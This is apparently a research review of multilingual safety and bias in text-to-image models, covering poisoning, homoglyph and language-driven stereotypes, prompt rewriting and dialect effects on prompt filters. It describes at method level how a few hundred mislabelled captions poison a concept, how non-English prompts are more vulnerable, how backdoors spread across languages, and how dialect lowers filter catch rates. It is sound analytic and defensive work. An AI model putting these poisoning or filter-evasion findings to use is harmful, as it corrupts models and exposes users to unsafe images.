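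Refusal rates are less useful for diagnosing image models of that kind, because they usually draw something whatever the prompt. Counting broken and irrelevant pictures serves the same purpose. A test that sorted images into harmful, harmless but relevant, and broken or irrelevant would have shown immediately that the zeros for Stable Diffusion 3.5 were misleading.

### Learning Chinese without Chinese captions

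The Chinese results may not hold for diffusion models in general. The study tested only two, and Stability AI made one of them, Large Turbo, by training a faster model to imitate the other, Large, so they amount to one test of one design. Their encoders were trained mainly on English, while the other five models all use a language model to process the prompt. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the image generator from the effect of the component that processes the prompt.

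Microsoft's Lens is a diffusion model that learned from English captions but also follows Chinese and French prompts. The most direct evidence that this ability comes from the encoder is an experiment in *Lens* with four small image models. All four had the same image generator and trained on the same 130 million pictures with English captions. They differed only in the language model used as the encoder. Three used different sizes of Qwen3, and the fourth used GPT-OSS, OpenAI's downloadable language model. The researchers tracked GenEval scores during training, both for English prompts and as an average over five languages.

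They concluded that a stronger encoder improves both results, and chose GPT-OSS. The average across languages includes English, so part of any gain could come from English alone. But the other four languages make up 80% of the average, so a model that followed only English could not do well on it.

The full-sized Lens scored 0.525 on the Chinese part of OneIG and 0.557 on the English part. Janus Pro, the model with the highest unsafe score in English, scored 0.240 in Chinese on the same benchmark. So Lens, a diffusion model trained on practically no Chinese captions, scored more than twice as high in Chinese as Janus Pro, a multimodal language model. The comparison is somewhat biased toward Lens because its prompt rewriter, which is on by default and seems to have been on for these results, may have translated the Chinese prompts into English before the encoder received them. The experiment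 with the four small models is therefore better evidence, though it shows less about the finished product.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced zeros on the Chinese safety test because it can't read Chinese, but Lens probably can. Lens might still score low in Chinese because its training data was cleaned, but then its English scores should be low too. If it scored low in both languages and drew harmless Chinese prompts correctly, that would point to the cleaned data rather than a failure to read Chinese.

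Inheriting a language from the encoder has limits, though. Derakhshani, Varghese and colleagues (2025) built NeoBabel, an image model trained on captions in English, Chinese, Dutch, French, Hindi and Persian. They compared it with models that also contained a multilingual language model but lacked this training. NeoBabel roughly matched the leading models on English prompts. On a version of GenEval translated into all six languages, it averaged 0.75, compared with 0.64 for the best competitor, BLIP3-o 8B. On a second translated benchmark, it led by 0.09.

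Training on captions in a language therefore still helps, even when the language model can already handle that language. But a result of 0.64 is much better than the broken pictures Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced from Chinese prompts.

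## Data poisoning measured in ten languages

Stable Diffusion 3.5 looked safe in the Chinese safety test because it could not interpret the prompts. But poor understanding of a language seems to make data poisoning easier. In the first experiment to compare languages, the ones the text encoder handled worst were the easiest to attack.

Data poisoning means planting misleading examples in the data a model learns from. For image models, the simplest kind is a picture with the wrong caption, such as a cat labelled as a dog. A model that learns from enough of these will draw a cat when someone asks for a dog. The attacker needs no access to the model, and the person who later types the prompt is not trying to bypass any safeguards. The planted pictures can also be harmful. *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2025) reports that poisoning can make a model produce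 unsafe images from innocent prompts, such as a request for a photo of a cat.

### How a few hundred captions can matter

A few hundred wrong captions can matter even when a model trains on hundreds of millions, because poisoned captions for a concept compete mainly with the clean captions for that concept and closely related ones. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) found that only about 0.1% of the captions in LAION-Aesthetic, a training set of 600 million captioned pictures, mention dogs. More than 92% of the concepts they counted appear with fewer than 240,000 pictures each.

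The team tested simple mislabelling on 121 objects and art styles, all in English. They first trained a model from scratch on a million pairs, which gave it an average of 2,260 clean examples related to each concept. With 500 poisoned pairs added, the attack succeeded 77% of the time according to a classifier and 82% according to human raters. With 1,000, the rates were 92% and 98%.

They also updated three existing models with 100,000 new pairs each. These models had already learned from about 986,000 clean examples per concept, yet 750 poisoned pairs produced a success rate of 85%, and 1,000 raised it above 90%. The attack worked better on concepts with fewer clean examples.

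### English captions, prompts in ten languages

Kakebayashi and Mori extended this design to ten languages in *Why Do Non-English Languages Exhibit Higher Vulnerability to Data Poisoning Attacks*, a short poster for the NDSS security symposium in February 2026. They used two of the same models, Stable Diffusion 2 and Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), whose CLIP-type encoders were trained mainly on English. The poison made four harmless swaps: dog to cat, airplane to car, cat to horse, and panda to sheep.

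The researchers fine-tuned each model's image generator on about 100,000 clean image-caption pairs plus between 0 and 1,000 poisoned ones. Every poisoned caption was in English. They then translated a fixed set of English test prompts, such as "a photo of" something, into Dutch, French, German, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. This tests whether a mistake learned in English carries over to prompts in other languages.

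Data poisoning also works in languages other than English, often with fewer poisoned pairs. On Stable Diffusion 2, the attack succeeded more often in all nine other languages than in English. With 100 poisoned pairs, the success rate was 29.8% in Indonesian and 24.9% in Japanese, compared with about 0.8% in English. With 250 pairs, the Indonesian and Japanese rates passed 50%. Results on SDXL were less uniform. Portuguese and Spanish were closer to English, but Indonesian, Japanese and Turkish remained highly vulnerable.

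These amounts of poison are small compared with the whole training set, but not compared with the clean examples of the same concept. If about 0.1% of the clean captions mentioned dogs, as in LAION-Aesthetic, then about 100 of the 100,000 clean pairs were dog examples, and 100 poisoned pairs would equal them in number.

Each rate comes from 1,000 images, so the sampling error on a figure like 29.8% is about three percentage points. The researchers labeled the images with a CLIP classifier, which agreed with human inspection 91.2% of the time. Labeling errors at that rate could obscure the difference between Portuguese and English on SDXL, but they are far too few to explain the Indonesian result. A larger uncertainty is how much the rates would change if the training were repeated, since the researchers report no repeated runs in the poster.

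The results also depend on how the classifier handled broken pictures. Shan and colleagues counted an image as a success if the classifier assigned it to anything other than the requested concept, so even their clean models had "success" rates of up to 8%. Kakebayashi and Mori's diagram marks a picture of the swapped-in class as a success, but the poster does not list the classifier's available labels. If the classifier had to choose between "dog" and "cat", it could have labelled a meaningless blur as a cat.

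The researchers reduced this risk by excluding every combination of language and class that the clean models failed to draw. They also ran the fine-tuning without poison, which checks for damage from the fine-tuning itself. The poster does not list the number of exclusions or the languages affected. The exclusions probably fell mostly on the languages that the models handled worst. If so, the averages for those languages are based on fewer than four swaps.

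### Data volume or distance from English

Kakebayashi and Mori tested whether Indonesian and Japanese are vulnerable because the models saw little text in them. They correlated the success rates for Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 poisoned pairs first with the number of training samples in each language, and then with each language's linguistic distance from English.

| Compared with attack success | Correlation (r) | p-value | Approximate 95% interval for r |
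| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training samples in the language | −0.388 | 0.303 | −0.84 to 0.37 |
| Linguistic distance from English | 0.858 | 0.003 | 0.45 to 0.97 |

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and the p-value is the chance of getting one at least this strong if the two quantities were unrelated. The distance result is significant at the usual 0.05 level, but the data-volume result is not. The amount of training text may still matter, as the intervals, which are not in the poster, show.

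They depend on the number of languages, *n*, which the p-values reveal. The standard test converts a correlation into

t = r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

The poster's correlations seem to cover nine languages, not ten. With nine languages, r = −0.388 gives t = −1.11 and a p-value of about 0.30, which matches the poster, while ten would give t = −1.19 and a p-value of about 0.27. The distance result also fits nine languages (p = 0.003) better than ten (about 0.0015). The missing language is presumably English, whose distance from itself is zero.

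A correlation across nine points has to be stronger than about 0.67 in either direction to be significant. If the true correlation between data volume and attack success were −0.6, a substantial effect, an experiment of this size would miss it more than half the time. The interval in the table extends to −0.84, so the data are compatible with a protective effect of training text nearly as strong as the measured effect of distance. They are also compatible with no effect, or with a modest one in the other direction.

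The choice of languages makes an effect of data volume harder to see. The correlation leaves out English, which has by far the most training text and, on Stable Diffusion 2, the lowest success rate. Excluding it is defensible because a single extreme point could dominate the correlation, but it also removes the data point that most supports an effect. The other nine languages cover a fairly narrow range of data volume, since none is low-resource.

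The sample counts may also not reflect how much of each language the model was trained on. Kakebayashi and Mori do not name the dataset they counted from in their poster. Counts from all of LAION-5B would include many captions that Stable Diffusion was not trained on, and the encoder may have been trained on a different mix of languages.

### What the distance measures

For linguistic distance, the researchers used a tool called lang2vec, which Littell, Mortensen and colleagues (2017), in *URIEL and lang2vec*, built from several linguistic databases. It represents each language as lists of numbers, and the distance between two languages comes from comparing their lists. Kakebayashi and Mori averaged three such distances:

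- **Syntactic distance** compares about a hundred features of grammar, such as whether the subject comes before the verb. Where the databases have gaps, the tool can estimate a feature from related, nearby and similar languages. That should matter little for ten well-studied languages.
- **Genetic distance** compares membership in language families and their branches. English shares the Indo-European, Germanic and West Germanic labels with German, but only the first of these with French.
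- **Geographic distance** starts from one point on the map for each language and compares how far those points lie from a fixed set of places around the globe.

Each part is a rough measure. Ng, Khan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Modality Matching Matters* that the map places English near London, although most of its speakers live elsewhere. The family lists ignore the shape of the family tree, so an ancient shared ancestor counts as much as a recent one. Many grammar features overlap, so the tool can count one difference several times and inflate the distance between two languages. The tool also has no principled way to combine its distances into one score, and a plain average is one of many options.

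The choice of the nine languages is a bigger problem. Six of them (Dutch, French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish) are Indo-European languages from western Europe. The other three, Indonesian, Japanese and Turkish, belong to other families, and only they remained highly vulnerable on both models. Knowing only whether a language is Indo-European might predict the success rates nearly as well as the more elaborate distance measure. So might any other trait that separates the same two groups, such as how many words a language shares with English.

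The test also treats closely related languages as independent observations. Spanish and Portuguese share much of their grammar and vocabulary, so if the attack works poorly in one, it will probably work poorly in the other. Counting them separately makes p = 0.003 look more decisive than it is.

Shared vocabulary seems a more likely cause than grammar, because a prompt like "a photo of a dog" contains hardly any grammar. Whether the encoder has learned the word for "dog" matters most. Geography can't affect an encoder directly, but neighbouring languages borrow each other's words.

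The researchers have since described their findings more cautiously. *A paper got accepted!*, a notice from their laboratory at Waseda University, summarises an extended journal version due in June 2027. The notice describes syntactic and genetic distance and weaker alignment in the encoder as "associated with" higher success rates, and it no longer mentions geography.

### Why a poorly understood word might be easier to corrupt

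Kakebayashi and Mori trace the problem to the text encoder, which would ideally assign similar numbers to the word for "dog" in every language. They plotted the encoded prompts for four concepts on a two-dimensional map and found that most of the European prompts lay near one another, while Indonesian, Japanese and Turkish each formed an isolated cluster. In those three languages, a prompt's position reflected its language more than its subject. This evidence is only suggestive, because such maps reduce hundreds of dimensions to two and can distort the gaps between clusters.

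If the Indonesian word for "dog" is far from the English one, English poison should have trouble affecting it. Earlier work on images suggests this too. Shan and colleagues found that poisoning one concept also affects related ones, and *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* identifies similarity between concepts as an important factor in the spread.

In *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!*, Beniwal, Panda and colleagues studied language models with backdoors, a kind of poisoning in which a hidden trigger sets off the bad behaviour. They found that a backdoor planted in one language can pass to others through the numerical representations that the languages share, which suggests that good alignment between languages helps the backdoor spread.

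The evidence from language models is mixed, though. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier result in which poisoning one or two languages affected more than ten others in GPT-4o, generally with success rates above 90%. But in the paper's own experiments, which poisoned three other models in English or Chinese by replacing 200 of 2,000 training samples, the attack did not transfer in any of the 24 tests in an unpoisoned language.

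The poster's explanation is that poor alignment may keep the model from learning robust features for a language, which leaves it easy to manipulate. This could outweigh weaker transfer of the poison. In a hypothetical example, an English request for a dog favours a dog over a cat by 10 points, and the poison shifts the balance by 6 towards a cat, so the model still draws a dog. In Indonesian, the original preference is only 2 points, so the model draws a cat even if the poison arrives at half strength and shifts the balance by only 3.

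If this is right, vulnerability should not keep rising with distance from English. Poisoned English data would not affect prompts in a language that the encoder couldn't process at all, but the model couldn't draw a dog from those prompts even without the poison. The researchers excluded such cases, so the experiment covers only languages that the models could at least partly process.

If this account is right, data volume should matter after all. An Indonesian word weakly linked to the right picture resembles the sparse English concepts that Shan and colleagues found easier to poison, and more Indonesian training text should strengthen that link. The correlation of −0.388 is in the expected direction but too weak to count as support.

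### Retraining the encoder

The strongest evidence for the encoder explanation comes from an experiment in which Kakebayashi and Mori fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on a million Indonesian samples and a million Japanese ones. They retrained only the image generator in one version, only the text encoder in another, and both in a third, then repeated the attack.

| Attack success with 100 poisoned pairs | Indonesian | Japanese |
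| --- | --- | --- |
| Before retraining | 29.8% | 24.9% |
| Image generator retrained | 15.6% | not given |
| Text encoder retrained | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Retraining the encoder lowered the attack success rate in both languages to about the English rate of 0.8%. Retraining the image generator on Indonesian reduced the success rate by only half, and retraining both components was little better than retraining the encoder alone. Changing one component at a time gives much better evidence than the correlations, which compare languages that differ in many ways.

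An English-dominated encoder can matter even when sample counts don't predict which languages are most vulnerable. The encoder's bias towards English affects all nine other languages, so it can make them all more vulnerable than English without determining their order. The encoder can also apply what it learned from English to similar languages. If half the words in a Dutch prompt resemble English ones, the encoder needs little Dutch training text to process it. An Indonesian prompt gets less of this help. Differences in the amount of Dutch or Indonesian text might then matter less than closeness to English, unless someone adds a great deal of text in the right language.

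Training the encoder on a million Indonesian samples nearly eliminated the gap, while training the image generator on them only halved it. The amount of text in a language can therefore matter a lot, but its effect depends on which component is trained on it, which a single count of training samples per language can't show.

The researchers did not retrain the encoder on a million English samples as a control. Doing so would have shown how much of the improvement came from Indonesian and Japanese text and how much from further training of any kind. The similar result in two unrelated languages makes it more likely that the language of the text mattered, but the researchers tested each version in the same language they had used to retrain it.

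The remedy probably makes these languages only as safe as English. If the retrained encoder gives the Indonesian and English words for "dog" similar numbers, larger amounts of English poison should work equally well in both languages. Shan and colleagues got success rates above 90% in English with 1,000 poisoned pairs on the same model. Repeating the experiment with the retrained encoder and 1,000 pairs would test this. A low success rate in Indonesian would suggest that retraining had done something other than give matching words in the two languages similar numbers.

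Retraining makes results in English slightly worse. A standard measure of image quality, on which lower is better, rose from 13.3 to 15.3, and the match between pictures and prompts fell from 0.318 to 0.313. The new data may pose a larger risk. Chen and Zhu (2026) found in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* that poisoning an encoder causes lasting distortions of meaning, even in prompts without the attacker's trigger. A developer who collects a million Indonesian captions from the web to repair an encoder therefore has to check them for poison.

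Both models in the experiment are several years old, and their CLIP encoders are unusually dependent on English. The gap between Indonesian and English may be much smaller in systems with multilingual encoders, such as Qwen-Image and Lens. The experiment also did not cover training from scratch, where clean captions in each language would compete with the poison from the beginning. But for older models that people still fine-tune on scraped data, a clean result in English is weak evidence of a clean result in Indonesian. In the experiment, 100 poisoned pairs had little effect in the English test but spoiled almost a third of the pictures in the Indonesian test.

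## How a prompt's script and language change the image

The script or language of a prompt can change the image even when nobody has poisoned the training data or otherwise tampered with the model. The result is often a stereotype that no safety classifier would flag.

### One character from another script

Some letters from different writing systems look almost identical, but computers store them as different characters. In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) put single look-alike characters into simple English prompts. Images from DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 often shifted towards a culture linked with the character's script, even though the meaning of the prompt hadn't changed.

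To measure how a single non-Latin character changes Stable Diffusion's images, researchers wrote 30 prompts about people, buildings and other subjects that vary by culture, such as food. For each prompt, they generated ten images with the character and ten without, starting from the same random noise. They used a separate CLIP model to measure how closely each image matched a version of the prompt that named the culture associated with the character, then calculated how much the character raised that similarity. The Greek character mainly affected buildings, the Korean one had a strong effect on people, and the Cyrillic one had the weakest effect overall. The effect could weaken or disappear in long, detailed prompts.

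Two experiments suggest that the text encoder causes this effect. In the first, the researchers subtracted the encoder's numbers for a Latin letter from its numbers for a non-Latin one, then added the difference to an encoded English prompt. The pictures changed much as they do when the prompt itself contains a non-Latin letter.

The second was an association test. For each script, the researchers took seven words for Western places and identities and seven for the culture linked with the script. They calculated:

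association of a word = average similarity to Latin letters − average similarity to the other script's letters

effect size d = (average for Western words − average for the other culture's words) / standard deviation across all 14 words

A positive d means the encoder links each script with its own culture. With two groups of equal size, d can't go above 2. The researchers tested Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder and M-CLIP, which was trained on about a hundred languages.

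| Script | CLIP, d | CLIP, p-value | M-CLIP, d | M-CLIP, p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greek | 1.81 | 0.0003 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Cyrillic | 1.86 | 0.0003 | −0.46 | 0.81 |
| Arabic | 1.81 | 0.0003 | −0.24 | 0.67 |
| Korean | 1.61 | 0.0006 | −0.23 | 0.66 |
| African letters | 1.07 | 0.021 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The CLIP results for Greek, Cyrillic and Arabic are about as strong as this test can produce. There are 3,432 ways to split 14 words into two groups of seven. The p-value of 0.0003 is about one in 3,432, so no other split separated the words as well as the real one did.

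M-CLIP shows no significant association. The test is so small that, by a rough calculation, it would miss any effect below about 0.9, so it can't rule out a modest association for a single script. But three of the five M-CLIP values are negative and the average is close to zero, so the results don't look like a weaker version of the CLIP bias.

This was early evidence that the language of the training data affects how well an attack works. The evidence is incomplete because the researchers compared only the encoders' numbers and generated no images with M-CLIP. The two encoders also differ in ways other than their training languages.

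The researchers then retrained the CLIP encoder for 500 steps to treat five look-alike characters as their Latin counterparts. This removed nearly all of the effect and barely changed image quality, which went from 17.05 to 17.22 on a measure where lower is better. Changing the encoder alone was enough, as it was in the retraining against poisoning. But the repair doesn't help someone who writes a whole prompt in Korean, and blocking non-Latin characters would prevent that person from writing in Korean at all.

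Translating whole words has a similar effect. *Navigating Cultural Chasms* (2023) reports that the cultural distance between the generated images grew as the researchers translated more of the prompt, especially for languages with non-Latin scripts.

### Following the language instead of the request

If someone asks in Finnish for a photo of a German man, a model might generate a German man or whatever it usually generates for Finnish prompts. *SoS*, short for "surface over semantics", measures which of the two the image resembles more.

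The researchers combined 171 cultural identities with the words "person", "woman" and "man" in three simple templates, which gave 1,539 English prompts. Native speakers checked machine translations into 13 other languages and rewrote the ones that were wrong or sounded unnatural. Seven models then made one image for every prompt in every language, or roughly 150,000 images. The score works as follows:

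1. An image encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers.
2. For each language, the researchers average the lists for all pictures made from prompts in that language.
3. For each identity, they average the lists for all pictures made from prompts that name it, in any language.
4. A picture's score is its similarity to the identity's average minus its similarity to the language's average.

If the picture of the German man had a similarity of 0.60 to the German average and 0.70 to the Finnish-language average, its score would be −0.10. A negative score means that the picture is closer to the average for the prompt's language than to the average for the nationality it names. Three annotators with Chinese, German and Indian backgrounds labelled 450 of the pictures, and the score matched their majority label 74% of the time. When the score was negative, the annotators agreed in 94.8% of cases.

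Every model except AltDiffusion had a negative average. These are the averages that the paper states:

| Model | Text encoder | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AltDiffusion | XLM-R, multilingual | 0.05 |
| Kandinsky 3 | Flan-UL2 | −0.007 |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | multilingual CLIP, plus ordinary CLIP | −0.043 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | two CLIP encoders | −0.048 |

Kandinsky 2.1 did almost as badly as Stable Diffusion XL, which has no multilingual encoder, even though Kandinsky's encoder appears to be the same multilingual one that did so well in the association test. One possible reason is that Kandinsky 2.1 officially supports only English and Russian, whereas AltDiffusion's developers also trained their image generator on captions in many languages. An encoder that covers a hundred languages may not help much if the rest of the model hasn't learned to work with them. This is a guess, because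 the comparison includes only one model of each kind.

AltDiffusion's exceptions fit the same idea. Its pictures followed the prompt language in Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, none of which were among its training languages. Turkish wasn't a training language either, but the researchers don't list it as an exception, so the training languages don't fully predict the exceptions. FLUX.1 followed the prompt language most strongly in Korean, Finnish, Japanese and Chinese.

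All the models except AltDiffusion showed what the researchers call a strong surface tendency in at least two languages. A tendency counts as strong if the model's median score in that language is in the lowest quarter of all such medians, so some model-language pairs would qualify even if every model did well.

To find where the effect arises, the researchers generated pictures from every fourth layer of the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Kandinsky 3. Scores were only slightly negative in the early layers, apart from Amharic in Stable Diffusion, and became more negative later. In Kandinsky 3, the European languages moved back towards neutral from layer 20, while most of the Asian languages kept becoming more negative. Some of the drop after the early layers may be an artefact, because those layers often produce something close to abstract noise, which can't closely resemble any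 culture.

A negative score can come from misread prompts as well as from stereotypes. More than 30% of the descriptions of Kandinsky 3's pictures for Hindi, Japanese, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Amharic prompts contained words like "butterflies" and "dreamlike", which seems to be a sign of comprehension failure. Such failures lower the score because all the misread prompts in a language produce similar pictures. The descriptions of other models' pictures suggest stereotypes. For example, FLUX.1's pictures for Chinese prompts covered 61.9% of the visual stereotypes that an existing dataset lists for Chinese people.

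### Grammar that forces a choice

Gender stereotypes are harder to compare across languages because an exact translation may not exist. English "doctor" can mean a man or a woman. German has "Doktorin" for a woman and "Doktor" for a man, but "Doktor" is also the traditional word for a doctor of unknown gender. A newer form, "Doktor\*in", combines the two. A translator has to pick one, and each choice adds information that the English word did not contain.

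*Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAGBIG, a benchmark covering 150 occupations and 20 adjectives in nine languages. Each occupation has a direct prompt with the job title and an indirect one that describes the work done by "a person". The benchmark adds feminine versions in the five languages with gendered job titles, and the gender-star form in German. Five multilingual models made 100 images with visible faces for each of the 3,630 prompts, and a classifier labelled each face male or female.

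The bias score is the average distance of each prompt's gender split from 50%. A score of 0 means an even split for every prompt, and 0.5 means every prompt produced only one gender. A model that drew only male pilots and only female nurses would score 0.5, even though half its pictures showed women.

All five models were biased in the languages they supported, but the size of the bias had no clear link to grammatical gender. Models were also biased in Chinese and Korean, which have no grammatical gender, so masculine job titles can't be the whole explanation. These titles still make the results for German or Spanish hard to interpret. When a model draws a man for "Doktor", the cause may be a stereotype or the word's narrower, masculine sense.

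Indirect prompts reduced the bias on average but didn't remove it, and the models followed them less reliably. MultiFusion, one of the five models, typically needed 122 attempts to produce 100 faces with indirect prompts, compared with 109 attempts with direct ones. Feminine job titles almost always produced women, so the models could draw female firefighters, but they rarely did unless the prompt specified a woman.

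The later study *Beyond Content* (Saeed, Raza and colleagues, 2025) tried to isolate the effect of grammar by using words whose grammatical gender conflicts with the stereotype, such as the feminine French word "sentinelle" (guard). It tested 200 such words from five languages on DALL-E 3, Ideogram 3 and Flux 1.1 Pro. Grammatically masculine words produced men in 73% of the pictures, compared with 22% for their English translations. Feminine words had little effect. In the paper's summary, they produced women in 38% of the pictures, compared with 28% for their English translations, but the detailed results average to 38% and 35%.

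Saeed and colleagues attribute the large masculine effect to grammar, but their results also imply that feminine words produced men in about 62% of pictures. If grammar were the only cause, feminine words should have pushed the pictures towards women about as strongly as masculine words pushed them towards men. Perhaps the models also tend to draw men for words they have learned less well, which would raise the male share for both groups.

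### What an unsafe score leaves out

The tests described in earlier sections don't detect these harms. For example, the word "saree" appears in more than 16% of the descriptions of AltDiffusion's pictures for Hindi prompts, although the prompts covered 171 identities and only a third of the prompts specified a woman. A filter should not block a request for a photo of a German woman, and an image checker should not block a picture of a woman in a saree. The unsafe score is therefore zero, and it would still be zero if every picture showed a woman in a saree. The problem is visible only when someone compares many pictures with their prompts.

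Some effects of language are harmless. Someone who asks in Hindi for a picture of a wedding and names no country may well want an Indian wedding. Whether a depiction is offensive also depends on local norms. The failure is clearer when the prompt names one culture and the picture shows another.

The language effect sometimes produces images that a safety classifier might flag. When Kandinsky 2.1 was given Chinese prompts that asked only for a person, a woman or a man, 24.7% of the descriptions of its images contained the word "blood". A prompt filter can't prevent this, because the prompts are harmless.

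A model can look both safe and fair when tested in a language it barely understands. In languages that the models hadn't been trained on, Friedrich and colleagues found gender splits close to even, but only because the pictures were nearly random. Some of those prompts took thousands of attempts to produce 100 faces.

### What better language support leaves behind

Newer systems seem much less sensitive to the prompt language, at least in the values their images convey. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave six current systems 960 social situations, such as a family setting the rules for their home, and scored the values in the images from −1 to 1. Switching from English to Chinese changed no value's score by more than 0.09 on average. Setting an English prompt in China instead of the United States raised the score for "power distance", roughly the acceptance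 of hierarchy, by 0.31. The researchers tested Thai and Hindi only on the three commercial systems, because the open ones handled those languages poorly.

That is encouraging, but the test measured values, not appearance. Parents and children could discuss the house rules as equals while wearing stereotyped clothes.

Low sensitivity to language can also mean that a model treats every user as an English speaker. In *Where Culture Fades*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) found that multilingual models often drew culturally neutral or English-looking pictures when a prompt in another language named only an object, such as a traditional building. AltDiffusion, which did best in the surface-over-semantics test, was one of the two models they examined closely. When the prompt also described the cultural style, AI judges identified the right culture in 44% of AltDiffusion's pictures, a much higher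 share than without the description. The model could draw the local style, but often didn't when the prompt was in the local language and left out the description.

Commercial systems can introduce stereotypes when they rewrite a prompt, before it reaches the text encoder. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) studied the rewritten prompts from DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. It used 280 everyday subjects, such as a living room, each in 31 combinations of language and country or region. The rewriters changed prompts set in the United States least, compared with English prompts that named no country. They added far more to prompts with non-Western settings and repeatedly used a narrow, stereotyped vocabulary.

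Language and country changed together in this design, so it can't separate their effects. But the researchers also ran an experiment entirely in English, with prompts set in the United States, Britain, Australia and India. They gave the original and rewritten prompts to two image models that have no rewriter, and concluded that the rewriting itself caused stereotyping in the pictures. Better multilingual training of the encoder wouldn't fix that, because DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 rewrote every prompt into English, and the encoder received English text that already contained any stereotype the rewriter had added.

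## Prompt filters and non-standard English

A system that rewrites every prompt into standard English may still run its filter first, on the user's original text. That text may be in a dialect of English that the filter has rarely encountered. *Not Safe for All*, an August 2026 audit by Kim, Choi and Kim, tested safety measures on five such dialects: African American English, Chicano English (a Spanish-influenced variety spoken in Hispanic communities in the United States), colloquial Singaporean English, Indian English and Jamaican English.

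### Six versions of each prompt

The audit started from 4,616 prompts in standard American English. The 2,216 harmful prompts came from *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a dataset whose 14 categories range from pornography and gore to company logos, cartoon characters and political figures. The 2,400 harmless prompts were captions of ordinary photographs, which the language model GPT-5.4 expanded. GPT-5.4 then rewrote all the prompts in the five dialects, producing 23,080 versions. It refused to rewrite some of the harmful prompts, and the researchers kept only prompts with all five versions.

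Each dialect prompt therefore has a Standard English counterpart that asks for the same picture, and a filter that responded only to content would make the same decision on both. To test the differences, the researchers used only the pairs on which a filter's decision changed and checked whether it changed in one direction more often than expected by chance.

They tested three prompt filters:

- **NSFW-T** is a small classifier that anyone can download. Its developer, michellejieli, in *Fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa-base for NSFW Classification*, trained it on 14,317 Reddit posts to recognise "inappropriate and unprofessional" text.
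- **LatentGuard** turns a prompt into numbers and measures how close they are to the numbers for a list of harmful concepts.
- **OpenAI's Moderation API** is the service that judged the pictures in the English-Chinese comparison. Here it received only the prompts.

| Variety of English | NSFW-T, harmful flagged | NSFW-T, harmless flagged | LatentGuard, harmful flagged | LatentGuard, harmless flagged | OpenAI, harmful flagged |
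| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard American | 71.6% | 15.6% | 37.3% | 3.8% | 30.0% |
| African American | 88.1% | 32.4% | 52.4% | 8.1% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 76.1% | 43.8% | 45.2% | 2.8% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 74.1% | 21.3% | 41.9% | 8.6% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 69.4% | 15.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 73.2% | 8.0% | 41.7% | 6.5% | 25.4% |

### Errors in opposite directions

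NSFW-T's main problem is that it flags harmless prompts. Its false positive rate rose from 15.58% in standard English to 43.75% in Chicano English and 32.37% in African American English. One harmless prompt asked for a photograph of an unmade bed with a laptop on it. NSFW-T flags anything that scores above 0.5, and it gave the standard English version 0.07 and the African American English version 0.69.

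OpenAI's service, by contrast, flagged at most 0.25% of harmless prompts in any variety, but it caught fewer harmful prompts in every dialect than in standard English. Only the drop for Indian English was small enough to be due to chance. In Jamaican English, the service caught 563 harmful prompts instead of 665, a drop of 4.60 percentage points.

LatentGuard is harder to classify. Kim and colleagues describe it as over-flagging harmful prompts, though flagging a harmful prompt is the correct decision. But its false positive rate roughly doubled in African American and Singaporean English. NSFW-T, by contrast, performed better in Jamaican English than in standard English on both measures.

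For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent over five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services missed hate speech that used indirect language and flagged replies that argued against hate speech. The paper also cites earlier work that found an association between features of African American English and hate speech labels. The over-blocking therefore has precedents, although a description of an unmade bed contains nothing resembling an insult.

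The choice of prompts partly explains why OpenAI's 30% for standard English looks poor. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists no category for copyright or political figures. Logos, cartoon characters, political figures and political metaphors account for 795 of the 2,216 harmful prompts, or 36%. The differences between versions of the same prompt are more informative than the absolute rates.

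### Dialect or unfamiliar text?

A filter might react badly to any text that looks unlike its training data, in which case dialect would be just one example. To check this, the researchers put random typos into the standard prompts. They used a CLIP encoder to measure how far each dialect version was from its standard twin, and adjusted the number of typos until the misspelled prompt was about equally far away. They then calculated:

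bias gap = change caused by the dialect − change caused by the typos

These are some of the results, in percentage points. Rounding accounts for differences of 0.01.

| Filter and prompts | Dialect | Change with dialect | Change with typos | Bias gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSFW-T, harmless | Chicano | +28.17 | −0.12 | +28.29 |
| NSFW-T, harmless | Jamaican | −7.54 | −0.14 | −7.40 |
| LatentGuard, harmful | African American | +15.12 | −3.64 | +18.75 |
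| LatentGuard, harmless | African American | +4.29 | +3.09 | +1.20 |
| OpenAI, harmful | African American | −3.11 | −1.16 | −1.96 |
| OpenAI, harmful | Jamaican | −4.60 | −2.79 | −1.81 |

The result is clear for NSFW-T, because typos hardly changed its false positive rate, but much less clear for OpenAI's service. Typos alone produced about 60% of the drop seen in Jamaican English, so the dialect itself may account for less than two points. Most of LatentGuard's extra false positives in African American English also appear with typos.

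Other evidence suggests that OpenAI's service is sensitive to spelling. *LionGuard 2* (2025) presents a filter built for local languages and compares it with OpenAI's service on Singlish (colloquial Singaporean English). The F1 score combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of flags that are correct. Random changes to spelling, capitals and punctuation lowered the F1 score of OpenAI's service from 64.0 to 52.2 and that of the local filter from 87.1 to 85.6.

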